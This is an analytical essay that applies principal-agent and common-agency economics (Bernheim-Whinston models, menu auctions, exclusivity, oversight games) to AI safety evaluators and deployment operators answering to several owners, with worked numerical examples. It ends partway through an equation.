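# Governing safety evaluators and deployment operators that answer to several owners

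## Principals, owners and the contractors who answer to them

A safety evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI system, or reviews a developer's safety practices, and reports what it finds. A deployment operator is a firm that runs an AI system on behalf of those who own or fund it. Both are contractors, and both may answer to several parties who want different things from the same work. A developer may want test results before a launch date, while a foundation that pays part of the evaluator's salaries wants those results published and an insurer wants to know what a failure would cost.

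Economists and political scientists have studied such arrangements for about fifty years as the principal-agent problem. A principal is a party that the contractor acts for and that can reward, punish or instruct it. Textbooks call the contractor the "agent", a term that could be confused with AI agents here. Some principals are also owners, meaning that they hold a share in the body or project the contractor serves and have a say over its budget. Few AI evaluators have joint owners in that strict sense, and most have several clients and funders instead. The evidence on joint ownership therefore comes mainly from other industries, for example from joint ventures (companies owned by two or more firms), and it applies to AI evaluators only as far as the arrangements are similar.

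### Why delegated work goes astray

A principal delegates when it gives another party conditional authority to act for it and keeps the power to revoke that authority. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues use roughly this definition for international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy*. The power to revoke is an important part of the definition, because a grant of authority that nobody can revoke is an abdication, as Tierney (2008) puts it in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, his study of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq.

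Delegation is risky partly because the principal does not know, before signing, how good the contractor is. An evaluator may claim expertise in biological weapons risk, and a developer without biologists cannot easily check the claim. Economists call this problem hidden information, or adverse selection. The review *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) lists the usual remedies: trial assignments and reference checks, credentials that are hard to fake, and terms that only a competent contractor would want to accept.

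After signing a contract, the principal cannot see how hard the contractor works. This problem is called hidden action, or moral hazard, and it is severe in safety testing. A report of no dangerous behaviour reads much the same whether the evaluator's staff searched for six weeks or for an afternoon. A serious accident would expose a poor search, but it may come years later or never.

Zhang and Papagiannidis set out the standard advice on paying contractors. A principal should pay for conduct, using fixed fees, set procedures and audits, where results are noisy or slow to arrive and it can observe the work fairly well. It should pay for results where it can measure them cheaply. A safety evaluator seems to suit payment for conduct. A deployment operator is closer to the results case, since its principals can count hours of downtime and unanswered requests, but basing pay on those counts alone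 would teach the operator to neglect whatever nobody counts.

This matters mainly because the contractor seldom wants exactly what the principal wants. Hawkins and colleagues call the resulting conduct "slack" and divide it into shirking and slippage. Shirking means doing less work than the principal wants, as when an evaluator reruns last year's tests on this year's model. Slippage means steering the work toward one's own preferences, as when an evaluator spends the client's money on a question that will make a good academic paper and skimps on the risk the client asked about.

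A contract cannot cover every event, because nobody can list them all in advance. The developer might update the model halfway through the tests, or the evaluator might find a danger outside the agreed scope and two of its funders might disagree about whether to tell a ministry. Somebody has to decide what to do in such cases. The rights to decide whatever the contract does not settle are called residual control rights, and much of the quarrel between several owners is over who holds them.

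No contract removes these problems, so economists measure what they cost. Zhang and Papagiannidis use the standard breakdown from a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, which has three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the contractor spends on proving itself trustworthy, and the loss that remains because the contractor still does not act quite as the principal would like. A sensible principal accepts some remaining loss, because at some point another audit costs more than it saves. A single principal can make this calculation alone, but when there are several, each can free ride by leaving the others to pay for an audit that would benefit them all.

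Discretion, in its plain sense, is the range of decisions that a contractor can take without a principal being able to forbid or reverse them. Hawkins and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the freedom that a principal grants by setting a goal and leaving the means open. They call the freedom that remains once all the controls are in place autonomy, which is nearer to the plain sense of discretion. Their distinction still matters, because a contractor with every freedom on paper may have very little in practice.

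### Three arrangements and a mixture

A contractor with one principal has one contract and one source of instructions. Arrangements with several principals fall into two types, depending on whether one principal can change the contractor's terms without the others' consent.

Owners form a collective principal when none of them can dismiss or redirect the contractor alone. They reach a decision among themselves, by vote or through a board, and then give the contractor a single instruction under a single contract. Tierney's examples are voters and their representative, legislators and their party leader, and states and an international organisation. A board often stands between the members and the contractor. *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) diagrams such a chain for the Asian Development Bank. *Delegation to International Organizations* (Nielson and Tierney, 2003) offers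 an agency theory of how member states rein in an organisation that has drifted from their interests, and tests it on the World Bank. A member that dislikes the outcome can leave the group. If the members fail to agree, the old instruction stands.

In common agency, several principals deal separately with the same contractor, each through its own contract or its own pressure. In Tierney's account, the US Congress and the President are both principals of a federal agency because either can monitor, reward or punish it without asking the other. Economists model common agency as a game, following work by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston in 1986. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) describes a game in which each principal, without coordinating with the others, offers the contractor a schedule of payments for different decisions. The contractor then chooses which offers to accept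 and what to do. The principals' incentives to pay depend on whether they want the same outcome or opposite ones.

Tierney uses "common agency" for both arrangements and calls the second "multiple principals", but economists reserve "common agency" for principals who deal with the agent separately. The economists' usage is more useful because the two arrangements fail differently. A collective principal that is divided gives no new instruction, while principals in common agency can give several conflicting instructions at once.

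In practice, owners often vote together and then also approach the contractor one by one. The Iraq inspectors show why such mixed cases are hard to interpret. Their principal was the UN Security Council, where a resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, so no single state could create the inspection body, direct it or dismiss its head. In 2002 and early 2003 the United States repeatedly pressed the inspectors to report that Iraq was in breach of earlier resolutions, but Tierney concludes that it "could do very little" to shape what they reported. Yet Hawkins and colleagues, including Tierney, had earlier used the inspectors as an example of a contractor with wide discretion over where to look but little autonomy, because the United States and other Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

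Tierney's later reading is better supported, since it rests on a full case study rather than a one-sentence illustration. But he worked from formal rules and left informal influence outside the theory, and he grants that such predictions will fail where staff respond mainly to money or outside interests. The formal rules governing an AI evaluator are far less extensive than those of a Security Council mandate, so informal pressure probably matters more for the evaluator.

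The mixture also occurs in ordinary public services. Voorn and van Genugten, in *Dealing with multiple principals in at arm's length organizations*, studied six Dutch companies, each owned by several municipalities, and found that the owners lobbied the company, free-rode and duplicated one another's governance work. An earlier literature review, *Multiple principals, multiple problems* by Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel (2019), lists the same problems, along with a tendency for the contractor to gain autonomy.

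### What evaluators and operators do, and for whom

An evaluation usually starts with an agreement on scope. The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, which may be no more than an ordinary user has, or may extend to versions without safeguards and to internal records. The evaluator tests, for instance, whether the model can help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. It then interprets the results and drafts a report, which the developer commonly reads before anyone else. An embedded evaluator differs in that its staff work inside the developer and have continuing access to internal systems.

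A deployment operator provides a service. It admits users, watches for misuse, installs updates and, in an emergency, switches the system off. A principal can dispute an evaluator's draft report, but it usually learns of an operator's decisions afterwards because they take effect at once. The operator also deals directly with the people it serves. *Monitoring in service triads consisting of buyers, subcontractors and end customers* (2011), a study of outsourced services, treats the end customer as a second principal beside the buyer, with aims that may conflict. It also notes that the buyer has no direct control over the service and depends entirely on the subcontractor for it.

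Behind both kinds of contractor stand much the same parties, in different roles.

| Party | Towards a safety evaluator | Towards a deployment operator |
|---|---|---|
| Equity owners | Absent where the evaluator is a nonprofit; in a commercial testing firm they choose the board | Choose the directors, approve the budget, bear profit and loss |
| Funders | Foundations and public bodies that renew or end grants | Lenders, or public bodies that pay for the service |
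| AI developer | Client and gatekeeper of the system under test | Often the supplier of the model, able to change or withdraw it |
| Insurers | Buy a risk assessment, or require one before giving cover | Set conditions for cover, or refuse it |
| Regulators | Order an evaluation, or decide whose evaluations count | License, inspect and fine |

A developer under test is usually the evaluator's client and gatekeeper. It may pay the fee, and it controls access to the system being tested, but it holds no share in the evaluator and has no vote on its budget. Its influence is therefore easy to underrate. It can end the work alone by refusing access, which an owner cannot do if the other owners outvote it.

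Some parties in the table are arguably not principals. Hawkins and colleagues would exclude any party that cannot both grant authority and revoke it. They treat everyone else who puts pressure on the contractor as a third party, however powerful. They object that if anyone who can affect another's payoffs is a principal, nearly every strategic relationship becomes delegation and the theory explains nothing. This objection is fair, and the working definition of a principal partly addresses it by requiring that the contractor act on the party's behalf. Under that definition, a regulator that commissions an evaluation is a principal, while one that can only fine the evaluator is part of the environment in which the evaluator works.

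Lawyers define a principal more strictly still. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* takes its definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law. Under this definition, both sides must agree that the agent acts on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the principal then becomes liable for what the agent does within that relationship. An evaluator that values its independence has good reason to refuse anyone's control, so it could have five principals in the economist's sense but none in the legal sense.

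### Channels of steering

Principals can influence a contractor through pay, but for a small organisation renewal probably matters more. A fee is hard to take back once the contract fixes it, whereas next year's contract is still open, and the evaluator knows this while writing this year's report. A principal can make its own renewal matter more by adding an exclusivity term, which stops the contractor from working for the principal's rivals, for a period or altogether. The form of funding also matters. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, argues that funding rules are part of how international organisations are governed, and the same reasoning applies here. Money paid into a common budget leaves the decision with the board, while money that a funder reserves for one project gives that funder a contract of its own. Two bodies with identical boards can therefore differ, with one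 answering to a collective principal and the other working under common agency.

The possibility that a principal will leave influences the contractor even when nobody mentions it. In a model of international organisations by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, all the members find it worthwhile to take part only if the secretariat is not too good at its job. The result is theoretical and concerns states, but evaluators may face a similar problem, because one that finds too much may lose the client whose systems it needs to see.

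The developer, more than any other principal, can influence the evaluator through access and information. It decides which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and with what background documents. Information also flows from the evaluator to its principals. A principal that receives weekly progress reports can object to a finding before it is settled, unlike one that sees only the final text.

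Appointment means choosing directors, the head of the evaluation team and sometimes individual testers. Nielson and Tierney list staff selection, monitoring, procedural checks and contracts among the ways states can regain control of an organisation. Appointment works slowly and requires formal standing, which owners have and clients usually lack.

One form of control over publication is a redaction right, a developer's contractual right to have specified information removed from the published report. The right has a legitimate purpose, because developers have real secrets and some test results would help an attacker. But it also lets the developer influence what every other principal learns. The last channel is the threat of a lawsuit, for example for breach of confidence or negligence. The threat can work even if the dispute never reaches court, because a large company can afford a lawsuit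 far more easily than a small evaluator can.

### An evaluator with three owners

In a simple example for comparing the arrangements, an AI developer, an insurer and a public body own an evaluator and provide 50%, 30% and 20% of its funding. Each has a say over its budget. The developer wants to release its AI model quickly, the insurer wants accurate estimates of the losses the model might cause, and the public body wants full publication. Developers rarely own part of the body that tests them, but the example gives the developer a share to simplify the analytical models.

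Suppose first that the three act as a collective principal and vote by share, with more than half needed to decide. The developer cannot pass anything alone with only 50%, but it can with either partner. The insurer and the public body together also hold 50%, so they can block the developer but never overrule it. The insurer's extra ten points give it no more power than the public body, because the developer can pass a decision with either. If the threshold rises to 75%, the developer and insurer can decide together with 80%, the developer and public body fall short with 70%, and the public body's vote never makes a difference. If each owner instead has one vote, any two can decide, so the other two can overrule the developer.

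Blocking a vote can matter as much as winning one, because the existing instruction stands when the owners deadlock. If the founding agreement has the evaluator publish everything unless the owners decide otherwise, a deadlock gives the public body what it wants. If the agreement requires the owners' approval before anything is published, a deadlock suits a developer that would rather keep the results private.

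Suppose the three owners keep their shares of the funding but contract with the evaluator separately, as in common agency. The developer pays for results by the launch date, the insurer for a loss estimate, and the public body for a complete public report. Each contract is reasonable alone, but they conflict because another month of testing would sharpen the insurer's estimate and delay the developer's launch, and a complete report may contain material that the developer's contract marks as confidential. The owners would have to settle these conflicts among themselves if they voted, but separate contracts leave them to the evaluator, which will weigh the three aims by what each owner pays, what each can withhold, and what the evaluator's own staff think is right.

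In the mixed case, the owners might vote for eight weeks of testing and a published summary. The developer might then privately ask for an early draft, the insurer might offer a little extra money for one more scenario, and an official from the public body might call to say that a longer summary would make next year's grant much easier. All three still want the evaluator to actually do the testing it reports, but each would prefer that another owner paid to check.

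## Models of payment when each owner sets its own incentives

Suppose the three owners each write the evaluator a separate contract instead of voting. Economic models of this arrangement assume that the evaluator responds to money. In these models, owners who pay for effort buy too little of it. Owners who pay for a decision, such as whether to publish a report, can get a sensible one, but the evaluator may collect a good deal of money just because the owners disagree.

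### The right price for the wrong amount of work

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) supplied the basic model, in which several risk-neutral principals share one contractor. They cannot see what the contractor does, but they can all see the outcome, which depends partly on its work and partly on luck. Each principal announces what it will pay for each possible outcome. The contractor adds up the offers, decides whether to take the job, and picks the action that suits it best. The offers are in equilibrium when no principal could do better by changing its own.

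Bernheim and Whinston proved that in equilibrium the owners' combined payments get the contractor to take its chosen action as cheaply as possible. Three owners who do not talk to each other still avoid paying three times for the same thing, because any of them can write a contract that offsets the others' offers and substitutes its own preferred scheme for the whole job. If the combined payments were higher than necessary, one of them would do this and keep the savings. The argument holds only if owners can charge the contractor for some outcomes as well as pay it for others.

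The action itself, however, is usually the wrong one. Separate contracts lead to the action the principals would have chosen together only if cooperating principals would have lost nothing by being unable to watch the contractor. Bernheim and Whinston list three cases that meet this condition: the contractor is indifferent to risk, does not care which action it takes, or already prefers the action that is best for the principals jointly, so that a flat fee is enough. Few evaluators fit any of these. A nonprofit that could miss its payroll after one bad year cares about risk, and a thorough search takes its staff more work than a superficial one.

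The proof that separate contracts fail assumes that the contractor's best action shifts smoothly as its pay changes. That assumption does not hold if the contractor can choose only among a few very different actions. If one of those actions is far better for the principals than the rest, they may all pay for it even without coordinating.

What the contractor can refuse also matters. Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, call common agency delegated if the contractor can reject any offer and keep the others, and intrinsic if it must accept all or none. An evaluator that sells tests to four developers is in the delegated case, since it can drop a client. A deployment operator with two regulators is in the intrinsic case, since it cannot accept one regulator's rules and decline the other's without leaving the market. Joint ownership is also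 mostly intrinsic, because a company cannot dismiss a shareholder.

Intrinsic agency is the harder of the two to predict. Martimort and Stole (2003) studied an intrinsic game between principals who compete on prices and found a large set of equilibria. The principals could sustain quite different outcomes through offers that the contractor never accepted. So two operators with the same owners and the same interests at stake might behave differently because of terms that nobody has used.

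### Three owners buy half the effort

Bernheim and Whinston also showed that, where more effort requires riskier pay, the contractor's effort is too low. Each of J principals gets only 1/J of the gain from stronger incentives but weighs it against the whole extra cost. The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a linear example of the kind Avinash Dixit used in 1996 to explain weak incentives in government.

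The contractor chooses an effort e, and output is e plus a random error with variance v. Effort costs the contractor ce²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The parameter r measures the contractor's dislike of risk. Owner i gains b_i from each unit of output and offers the contractor a fixed fee plus s_i per unit, where s_i is the slope of the contract. The owners' gains per unit sum to b, and their slopes sum to s.

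The contractor earns s for another unit of output and bears a cost of ce for producing it, so it stops at e = s/c. The uncertainty in its pay is as bad for it as a certain loss of rvs²/2, which is the standard formula when errors follow a normal distribution and the dislike of risk does not change with wealth. Owner i can adjust its fixed fee until the contractor is only just willing to sign. It therefore does best by maximising the surplus that it and the contractor share, counting the other owners' payments as income. If the other owners' slopes add up to o_i, that surplus is

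(b_i + o_i)·s/c − s²/(2c) − rvs²/2.

Owner i takes o_i as given and picks the total slope s that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives b_i + o_i − s − rcv·s = 0, and since s is o_i plus the owner's own slope,

s_i = b_i − rcv·s.

Adding this up over n owners gives s = b − n·rcv·s, or

s = b/(1 + n·rcv).

With b = 1 and rcv = 1, a single owner would offer a slope of 0.50, while three separate owners offer a combined slope of 0.25, so the contractor works half as hard. If c is also 1, the total surplus falls by a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.1875. The loss comes entirely from the owners buying too little effort, since an effort of 0.25 costs 0.0625 in work and risk whether one owner buys it or three do.

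More noise weakens the incentives further. If rcv is 4, a single owner offers an incentive of 0.20, and three owners together offer about 0.08. Safety testing is probably closer to this noisy case, because whether a test turns up a dangerous behaviour depends heavily on luck.

The split among the owners is stranger than the total. Suppose output is the thoroughness of testing and each owner's gain from it matches its share of the funding.

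| Owner | Gain per unit of output | Payment per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Insurer | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Public body | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The public body wants thorough testing, yet its contract pays the evaluator more when there is less of it. If the public body offered only a flat fee, the other two owners would provide a slope of 0.30 (holding their offers fixed). Lowering the total slope slightly would then lose the public body output it values at 0.20 for each unit of effort lost, but would also relieve the evaluator of risk worth 0.30. The public body comes out ahead because the evaluator accepts a lower fixed fee in return, in effect buying insurance against the other owners' contracts.

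When the public body moves from a flat fee to its slope of −0.05, it and the contractor together gain 0.0025, while the other two owners, the developer and the insurer, lose 0.025, ten times as much. Each owner in the table pays 0.25 less per unit than it would if the contractor did not mind risk, so an owner that gains less than 0.25 from each unit ends up with a negative slope.

In practice, an owner may have no way to charge the evaluator for doing good work. If the public body cannot go below a flat fee, the others adjust and the total slope rises only slightly, to about 0.27, because most of the weakness comes from the developer and the insurer holding back.

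The total slope also depends only on the sum of the owners' gains and the number of owners. Suppose the developer dislikes thorough testing, with a gain of −0.2, while the public body gains 0.9 and the insurer 0.3. The sum is still 1 and the total slope is still 0.25, but the public body pays 0.65 per unit of testing and the developer's contract deducts 0.45. The evaluator's effort is unchanged, but far more money passes through its accounts. If the owners' gains and losses cancelled exactly, the total slope would be zero and the evaluator would act as it would on a flat fee. This agrees with a more general result of Bernheim and Whinston for owners with exactly opposed interests.

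Incentives can be even weaker when good work requires a large initial investment. Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer (2017) developed this point in *Sticking Points* for American health insurers that share the same doctors. The insurers would all save money if the doctors bought electronic record systems, but an insurer that pays for this also benefits its rivals' patients, so each offers too little. Because the system has a fixed cost, an insurer also has no reason to offer an incentive unless it expects the others to do so. All of them may then keep paying by the visit, with no incentive for better coordination.

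An evaluator's owners could face the same trap. If a secure testing facility costs 10 and two owners would each gain 8 from it, they should build it together, but neither will pay 10 alone. An outside grant of 1 changes nothing, because the remaining cost of 9 is still more than 8. A grant of 3 lowers the cost to 7, so either owner would build it alone. Frandsen and colleagues conclude similarly that incentive payments from Medicare, the public health insurer, can prompt private ones, but only if they are large enough. Where the problem is only ordinary free riding, public incentives partly or fully replace private ones.

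Incentives need not be weak when there are several principals, according to *Incentives in Common Agency*. The paper describes a scheme of contingent monitoring that lets principals coordinate the incentives they give a contractor that divides its effort among several tasks. Under this scheme, the contractor comes to treat work on one task as raising its income from the others. The scheme requires the contractor's aversion to risk to fall quickly enough as it grows richer, which would be hard to verify for any real evaluator.

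The owners could also pay the evaluator through a go-between. Bernheim and Whinston consider a risk-neutral go-between that the principals pay according to the outcome and that alone pays the contractor. In the example, each owner would offer the go-between its full gain per unit, and the go-between would offer the evaluator a slope of 0.50, as a single owner would. This works only if no owner can contract with the evaluator directly, because an owner that can do so will use its own contract to undo the arrangement. The go-between must also bear the risk, so a pooled fund for AI testing that passes on fixed grants would not have this effect, although it would look similar.

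### Paying for a decision

The models so far assume that owners pay for effort they cannot see. Owners can see whether a report is published, so paying for publication needs a different model. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), each principal offers the contractor a menu, which is a schedule of payments for different decisions. The contractor chooses the decision that benefits it most, counting both the payments and its own preferences, and every principal pays what it promised for that decision.

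Suppose full publication, compared with publishing nothing, is worth 6 to the public body, −4 to the developer and −1 to the insurer, so the owners as a group gain 1 from it. The developer and insurer would together pay up to 5 to prevent publication, so the public body must offer 5 to get it. The evaluator publishes and collects the 5. The public body gains 1 after paying, while the developer and insurer pay nothing but lose 4 and 1.

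The evaluator earns that money only because the owners disagree. If the developer and insurer did not mind publication, the evaluator would publish for nothing. If the developer's loss were 4.5, the public body would have to pay 5.5. Bernheim and Whinston note that the decision-maker's pay rises with the conflict between the bidders. A contractor in this position has little reason to help its owners agree.

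Active systems theory, a separate line of research, reached a similar result. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of this research, describes principals who share the cost of the contractor when their interests are close. When their interests are nearly opposed, one principal pays the whole cost and overpays. With two equally strong principals, the only remaining equilibria are efficient, and the contractor takes all the profit.

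If the owners voted instead, the developer and insurer, who hold 80% of the votes between them, would block publication, even though the owners as a group would gain from it. If the public body could pay the other two for their consent, it would need to pay the same 5, but the money would compensate them for their losses, whereas under separate contracts the evaluator keeps it.

The prediction that the evaluator will publish relies on the principals offering truthful menus. Bernheim and Whinston call a menu truthful if the differences between its payments match the differences in what the decisions are worth to the principal, except that no payment falls below zero. They proved that truthful menus always produce an efficient decision and that a principal never loses by using one, whatever the others offer. The outcomes that truthful menus produce are also essentially the only ones that survive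 when principals can talk and arrange to change their offers together. In *Common Agency and Coordination*, Dixit, Grossman and Helpman (1997) extended the efficiency result to cases where an extra unit of money is worth less to someone the more they already have.

But menu auctions have other equilibria, and some are bad. The bad ones tend to arise when a compromise is available. In the example, the compromise could be a redacted report that is worth nearly as much to the public body and is much less harmful to the developer.

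| Decision | Public body | Developer | Insurer | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 6 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| Redacted report | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| No report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With truthful menus, the public body offers 2 for the full report and 1 for the redacted one. Its opponents together offer 2 for no report and 1 for the redacted one. The evaluator is paid 2 whatever it decides, and it chooses the redacted report, which is best for the group.

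Now suppose that the public body offers money only for the full report and its opponents offer money only for silence. Both sides bid 5, and the evaluator publishes the full report. No owner can do better by changing only its own offers. The public body would have to pay 5 for a redacted report that is worth 5 to it, and the developer would have to pay 5 to reduce its loss by 3. All three owners are worse off than with truthful menus, while the evaluator earns 5 instead of 2 because no owner offered money for the redacted report.

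In 2001, Georg Kirchsteiger and Andrea Prat tested in the laboratory whether people bid truthfully. They proposed a simpler pattern, in which each principal puts all its money on one decision, and their subjects' behaviour fitted it much better than it fitted truthful menus. The two patterns lead to the same result when there are only two decisions, so the simple publication example still holds, but the version with a compromise does not. Laboratory subjects don't have lawyers and months to negotiate, as an evaluator's owners may, but the owners might well still argue only about whether to publish and never offer money for anything in between.

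The model also treats a unit of money as equally useful whoever pays it. Bernheim and Whinston relax this assumption by letting some principals reward the contractor more cheaply than others, which gives those principals more influence. This may matter a great deal for AI evaluators, because a developer gives up little by granting access to an unreleased model, and that access could be worth a lot to the evaluator. In the original example with two decisions, the evaluator keeps the report private if the developer's favours are worth more to the evaluator than 1.25 times what they cost the developer, even though the owners as a group would still gain from publication.

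These models also assume that everyone knows what the evaluator wants. If only the evaluator knows how much a decision would cost it, each owner trims its offer to avoid overpaying an evaluator that would have agreed for less. When several owners on the same side do this separately, their combined offer falls further than a single owner's would. Martimort and Stole call this an informational version of the tragedy of the commons. They also found that a side has more influence when its members' stakes are unequal, since a small stakeholder may drop out altogether while a large one keeps paying.

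Owners who foresee these problems may prefer to ban separate payments. In Dixit and colleagues' tax policy model, interest groups compete for transfers until the government captures all the gains, and the groups would have done better to agree beforehand not to lobby for transfers. Such an agreement is only useful if the owners find out who breaks it, and the contractor is often best placed to tell them. *Competing mechanisms in games played through agents* offers some encouraging evidence from a laboratory experiment with competing principals and several agents. More than half the time, the agents told the truth about which principal had departed from the arrangement, although they could have gained by colluding on a false report. The experiment is only loosely comparable to the case of a lone evaluator, which has no fellow agents to contradict it.

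### Exclusivity

An owner that dislikes competing for the contractor's attention may try to pay the contractor to work for it alone. *Exclusive Dealing* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) analysed this for manufacturers that sell through a shop, and the same reasoning applies to developers and evaluators.

In one simple model, two manufacturers, A and B, bid for a retailer. Each names the profit it wants if the retailer sells only its goods and if the retailer sells both manufacturers' goods. The retailer then chooses whose goods to sell. In testing, the developers are the manufacturers and the evaluator is the retailer. Suppose the evaluator's work creates a surplus of 10 if it serves only developer A, 7 if it serves only developer B and 14 if it serves both. The evaluator serves both, and each developer earns the surplus its presence adds, which is 7 for A (14 minus 7) and 4 for B (14 minus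 10). The evaluator keeps the remaining 3.

Now suppose that the two developers' incentives interfere, as in the effort example, and that serving both creates only 9. Exclusive work for A is then the better arrangement. Developer B would offer the evaluator up to 7, so A must pay 7 and keeps 3. The evaluator earns more than it did with two clients. *Multi-Principal Competition for an Exclusive Agent* (2026) models two principals competing for one agent, and there too each principal's offer sets the minimum that the other must beat.

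Bernheim and Whinston conclude that the parties choose whichever arrangement, exclusive or shared, gives them the largest joint surplus after allowing for any waste in the contracts. They also conclude that the parties write an explicit exclusivity term only if sharing the contractor would cause such waste. Without that waste, serving a second client only adds opportunities, so the parties don't need a clause to forbid it.

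This resembles a defence of exclusive contracts that the American jurist Robert Bork made in 1978. He was writing about *Standard Fashion v. Magrane-Houston*, a 1922 case in which the court struck down a contract that barred a Boston shop from selling other makers' dress patterns. Bork argued that the manufacturer must have paid the shop for exclusivity, so the shop must have judged the deal worthwhile, and its judgement would reflect what customers wanted.

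The defence is weaker when the deal affects people who are not part of it. Bernheim and Whinston analyse a case where a manufacturer needs to sell in more than one market to keep its costs down. Shutting it out of the market that develops first reduces competition in the next one, and the retailer there bears the loss despite having no say in the first deal. Exclusive contracts with evaluators can also affect outsiders. A regulator or a member of the public may want one body to test several developers' models in the same way, so that the results are comparable. A contract that ties one evaluator to one developer does not reflect that interest.

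Banning exclusivity is a risky remedy, because the parties can reach much the same result by clumsier means. Bernheim and Whinston mention British Airways, which gave travel agents rebates for buying a large quantity, or a high proportion, of their customers' travel from it. Virgin Atlantic sued, alleging that the rebates amounted to exclusive dealing. A developer could similarly book so many weeks of testing that the evaluator has no staff left for anyone else. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, a ban can reduce welfare even when no exclusion would have occurred without it.

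### Threats in place of payments

A payment offer that a contractor is free to decline cannot leave it worse off, but a threat can. Most models of common agency leave threats out, or treat a punishment as a fine that the principal collects. But when a developer cuts off an evaluator's access, the developer collects nothing. The evaluator loses access to the systems it studies, and the developer loses a tester that already knows them.

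Suppose the developer threatens to withdraw access worth 5 to the evaluator if it publishes the report, and the public body threatens to end a grant worth 4 if it does not. The evaluator keeps the report private and loses the grant, so its owners' disagreement leaves it 4 worse off, whereas in the menu auction the same disagreement earned it 5. The evaluator's payoff therefore depends heavily on whether its owners compete with rewards or punishments, even if the amounts are similar.

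When a single principal can see exactly what the contractor does, it loses almost nothing by making a threat that the contractor always obeys, because it never has to carry the threat out. A principal with only a noisy sign of what happened will sometimes have to punish. For example, a developer that hears of a leaked finding may not know whether the evaluator leaked it. If the developer never punishes in doubtful cases, its threat loses its force, so it will sometimes punish an evaluator that did as it was told, and bear part of the damage itself. When two principals make opposed demands, at least one of them has to carry out its threat or admit that it was bluffing.

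Delegated agency gives some protection here, because an evaluator with six clients can stop working for one that bullies it. An operator cannot leave its regulator in the same way, and an evaluator that depends on one developer's models for most of its work is not much freer to leave that developer.

### Rewards that no contract mentions

One objection to applying these models to evaluators is that no serious evaluator would sign a contract that paid it 5 for keeping a report private, and its other clients would stop trusting it if it did. Evaluators can work for fixed fees, which on paper have a slope of zero.

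This rules out the contracts in the models but not the incentives. Menu auctions do not require cash. One of Bernheim and Whinston's examples is a government regulator who retires from public service into a lucrative job in the industry. An evaluator's staff could face a similar incentive, since they may hope to work for a developer one day. The likely rewards for the organisation itself are the next contract and continued access.

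The size of such a reward is easy to calculate in principle. Suppose an evaluator would gain 20 from another year's contract with the developer, and thinks renewal is 25 percentage points more likely if it keeps the report private. Keeping it private is then worth 5 to the evaluator, exactly what the public body had to pay for publication in the menu auction. The evaluator's guess about the developer's reaction is enough to create this reward, even though the developer has offered nothing and may not even have thought about it.

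Renewal is a less precise incentive than a written menu. A menu can set separate prices for the full report, a redacted report and no report. Renewal is a single decision about a whole year's work, so the evaluator has to guess which part the client liked. A client can signal that it wants silence, but it will struggle to signal that it would pay 1 for a redaction. Implicit rewards therefore probably push owners towards the simple bids of the laboratory test, in which each side bids only for its favourite outcome and not for the compromise.

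A promise of renewal is also hard to enforce. The evaluator cannot sue a developer that hinted at another contract and then hired someone else, so the hint is credible only while the developer still expects to need the evaluator. This makes it hard to justify applying the menu auction's exact numbers to real cases. It is safer to use the model to predict the direction of the pressure and the advantage of a principal that can give something valuable while giving up little itself.

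The effort model applies less well here. Clients decide whether to renew based on what they can observe, which includes punctual reports and pleasant meetings as well as findings. A client that renews on this basis gives the evaluator a real incentive to do those things well, but hardly any to search harder for dangers that the client would never know the evaluator had missed.

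## Models of oversight and of the contractor's discretion

An owner can look for what its evaluator missed by hiring a second team to repeat some of the tests, or by sending an engineer to read the logs. When there are several owners, each can also wait for another to do it. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether extra overseers increase or reduce control over a government agency, and formal models help to explain why. The effect depends on who pays for a check, who learns the result, and whether one check is useful without another.

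### One check informs everyone

*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) models two legislative committees that oversee the same agency. The committees' goals do not conflict, since both want the agency's project done cheaply. The agency knows how difficult the project is, but the committees see only the final cost, which depends on both the difficulty and the agency's effort to save money. An agency with an easy project is therefore tempted to claim that it is hard.

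Each committee first decides whether to buy an audit. The audit reveals the true difficulty with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. Each committee learns whatever the other learns, because much oversight takes place in public and committees keep track of each other's work. Each committee then offers the agency its own rewards, which here are favours or public embarrassment rather than money. Finally, the agency decides how hard to work.

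Without an audit, the committees don't know how hard the agency's project is. If they offer enough reward to get good work on a hard project, an agency with an easy project can collect the same reward for little effort. A single committee would limit this by demanding less effort on harder projects. When two committees set their rewards separately, each makes this reduction, so the agency's effort falls further, much as the evaluator's effort fell under separate contracts in the payment models. A successful audit reveals the project's difficulty and makes both reductions unnecessary, so the agency works as hard as a single, fully informed committee would want.

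An audit can therefore be worth a lot to both committees, but it raises the same problem as the shared testing facility. If a perfect audit is worth X to each committee and costs between X and 2X, neither buys it. The problem doesn't arise outside that range, because one committee will buy an audit for its own benefit if it costs less than X, and an audit that costs more than 2X costs more than it is worth to both together.

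The evaluator's three owners would face the same difficulty. Suppose a check always succeeds, informs everyone and is worth 3 to each owner. If it costs 4, no owner will buy it alone, although it is worth 9 to them together, 5 more than it costs.

If the check costs 2, any owner would rather buy it than go without. In one equilibrium the insurer always checks and the others never do. This is efficient, but the insurer pays the whole cost. The owners may have no way to agree on who should check, and if they all behave alike, each will check only some of the time. Game theorists call this situation the volunteer's dilemma.

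Suppose there are n owners, each of whom gains b from a check that costs c, and each stays away with probability q. An owner's own check makes a difference only if the other n − 1 all stay away. Owners leave the matter to chance only if checking and not checking are equally attractive, so

b·q^(n−1) = c,

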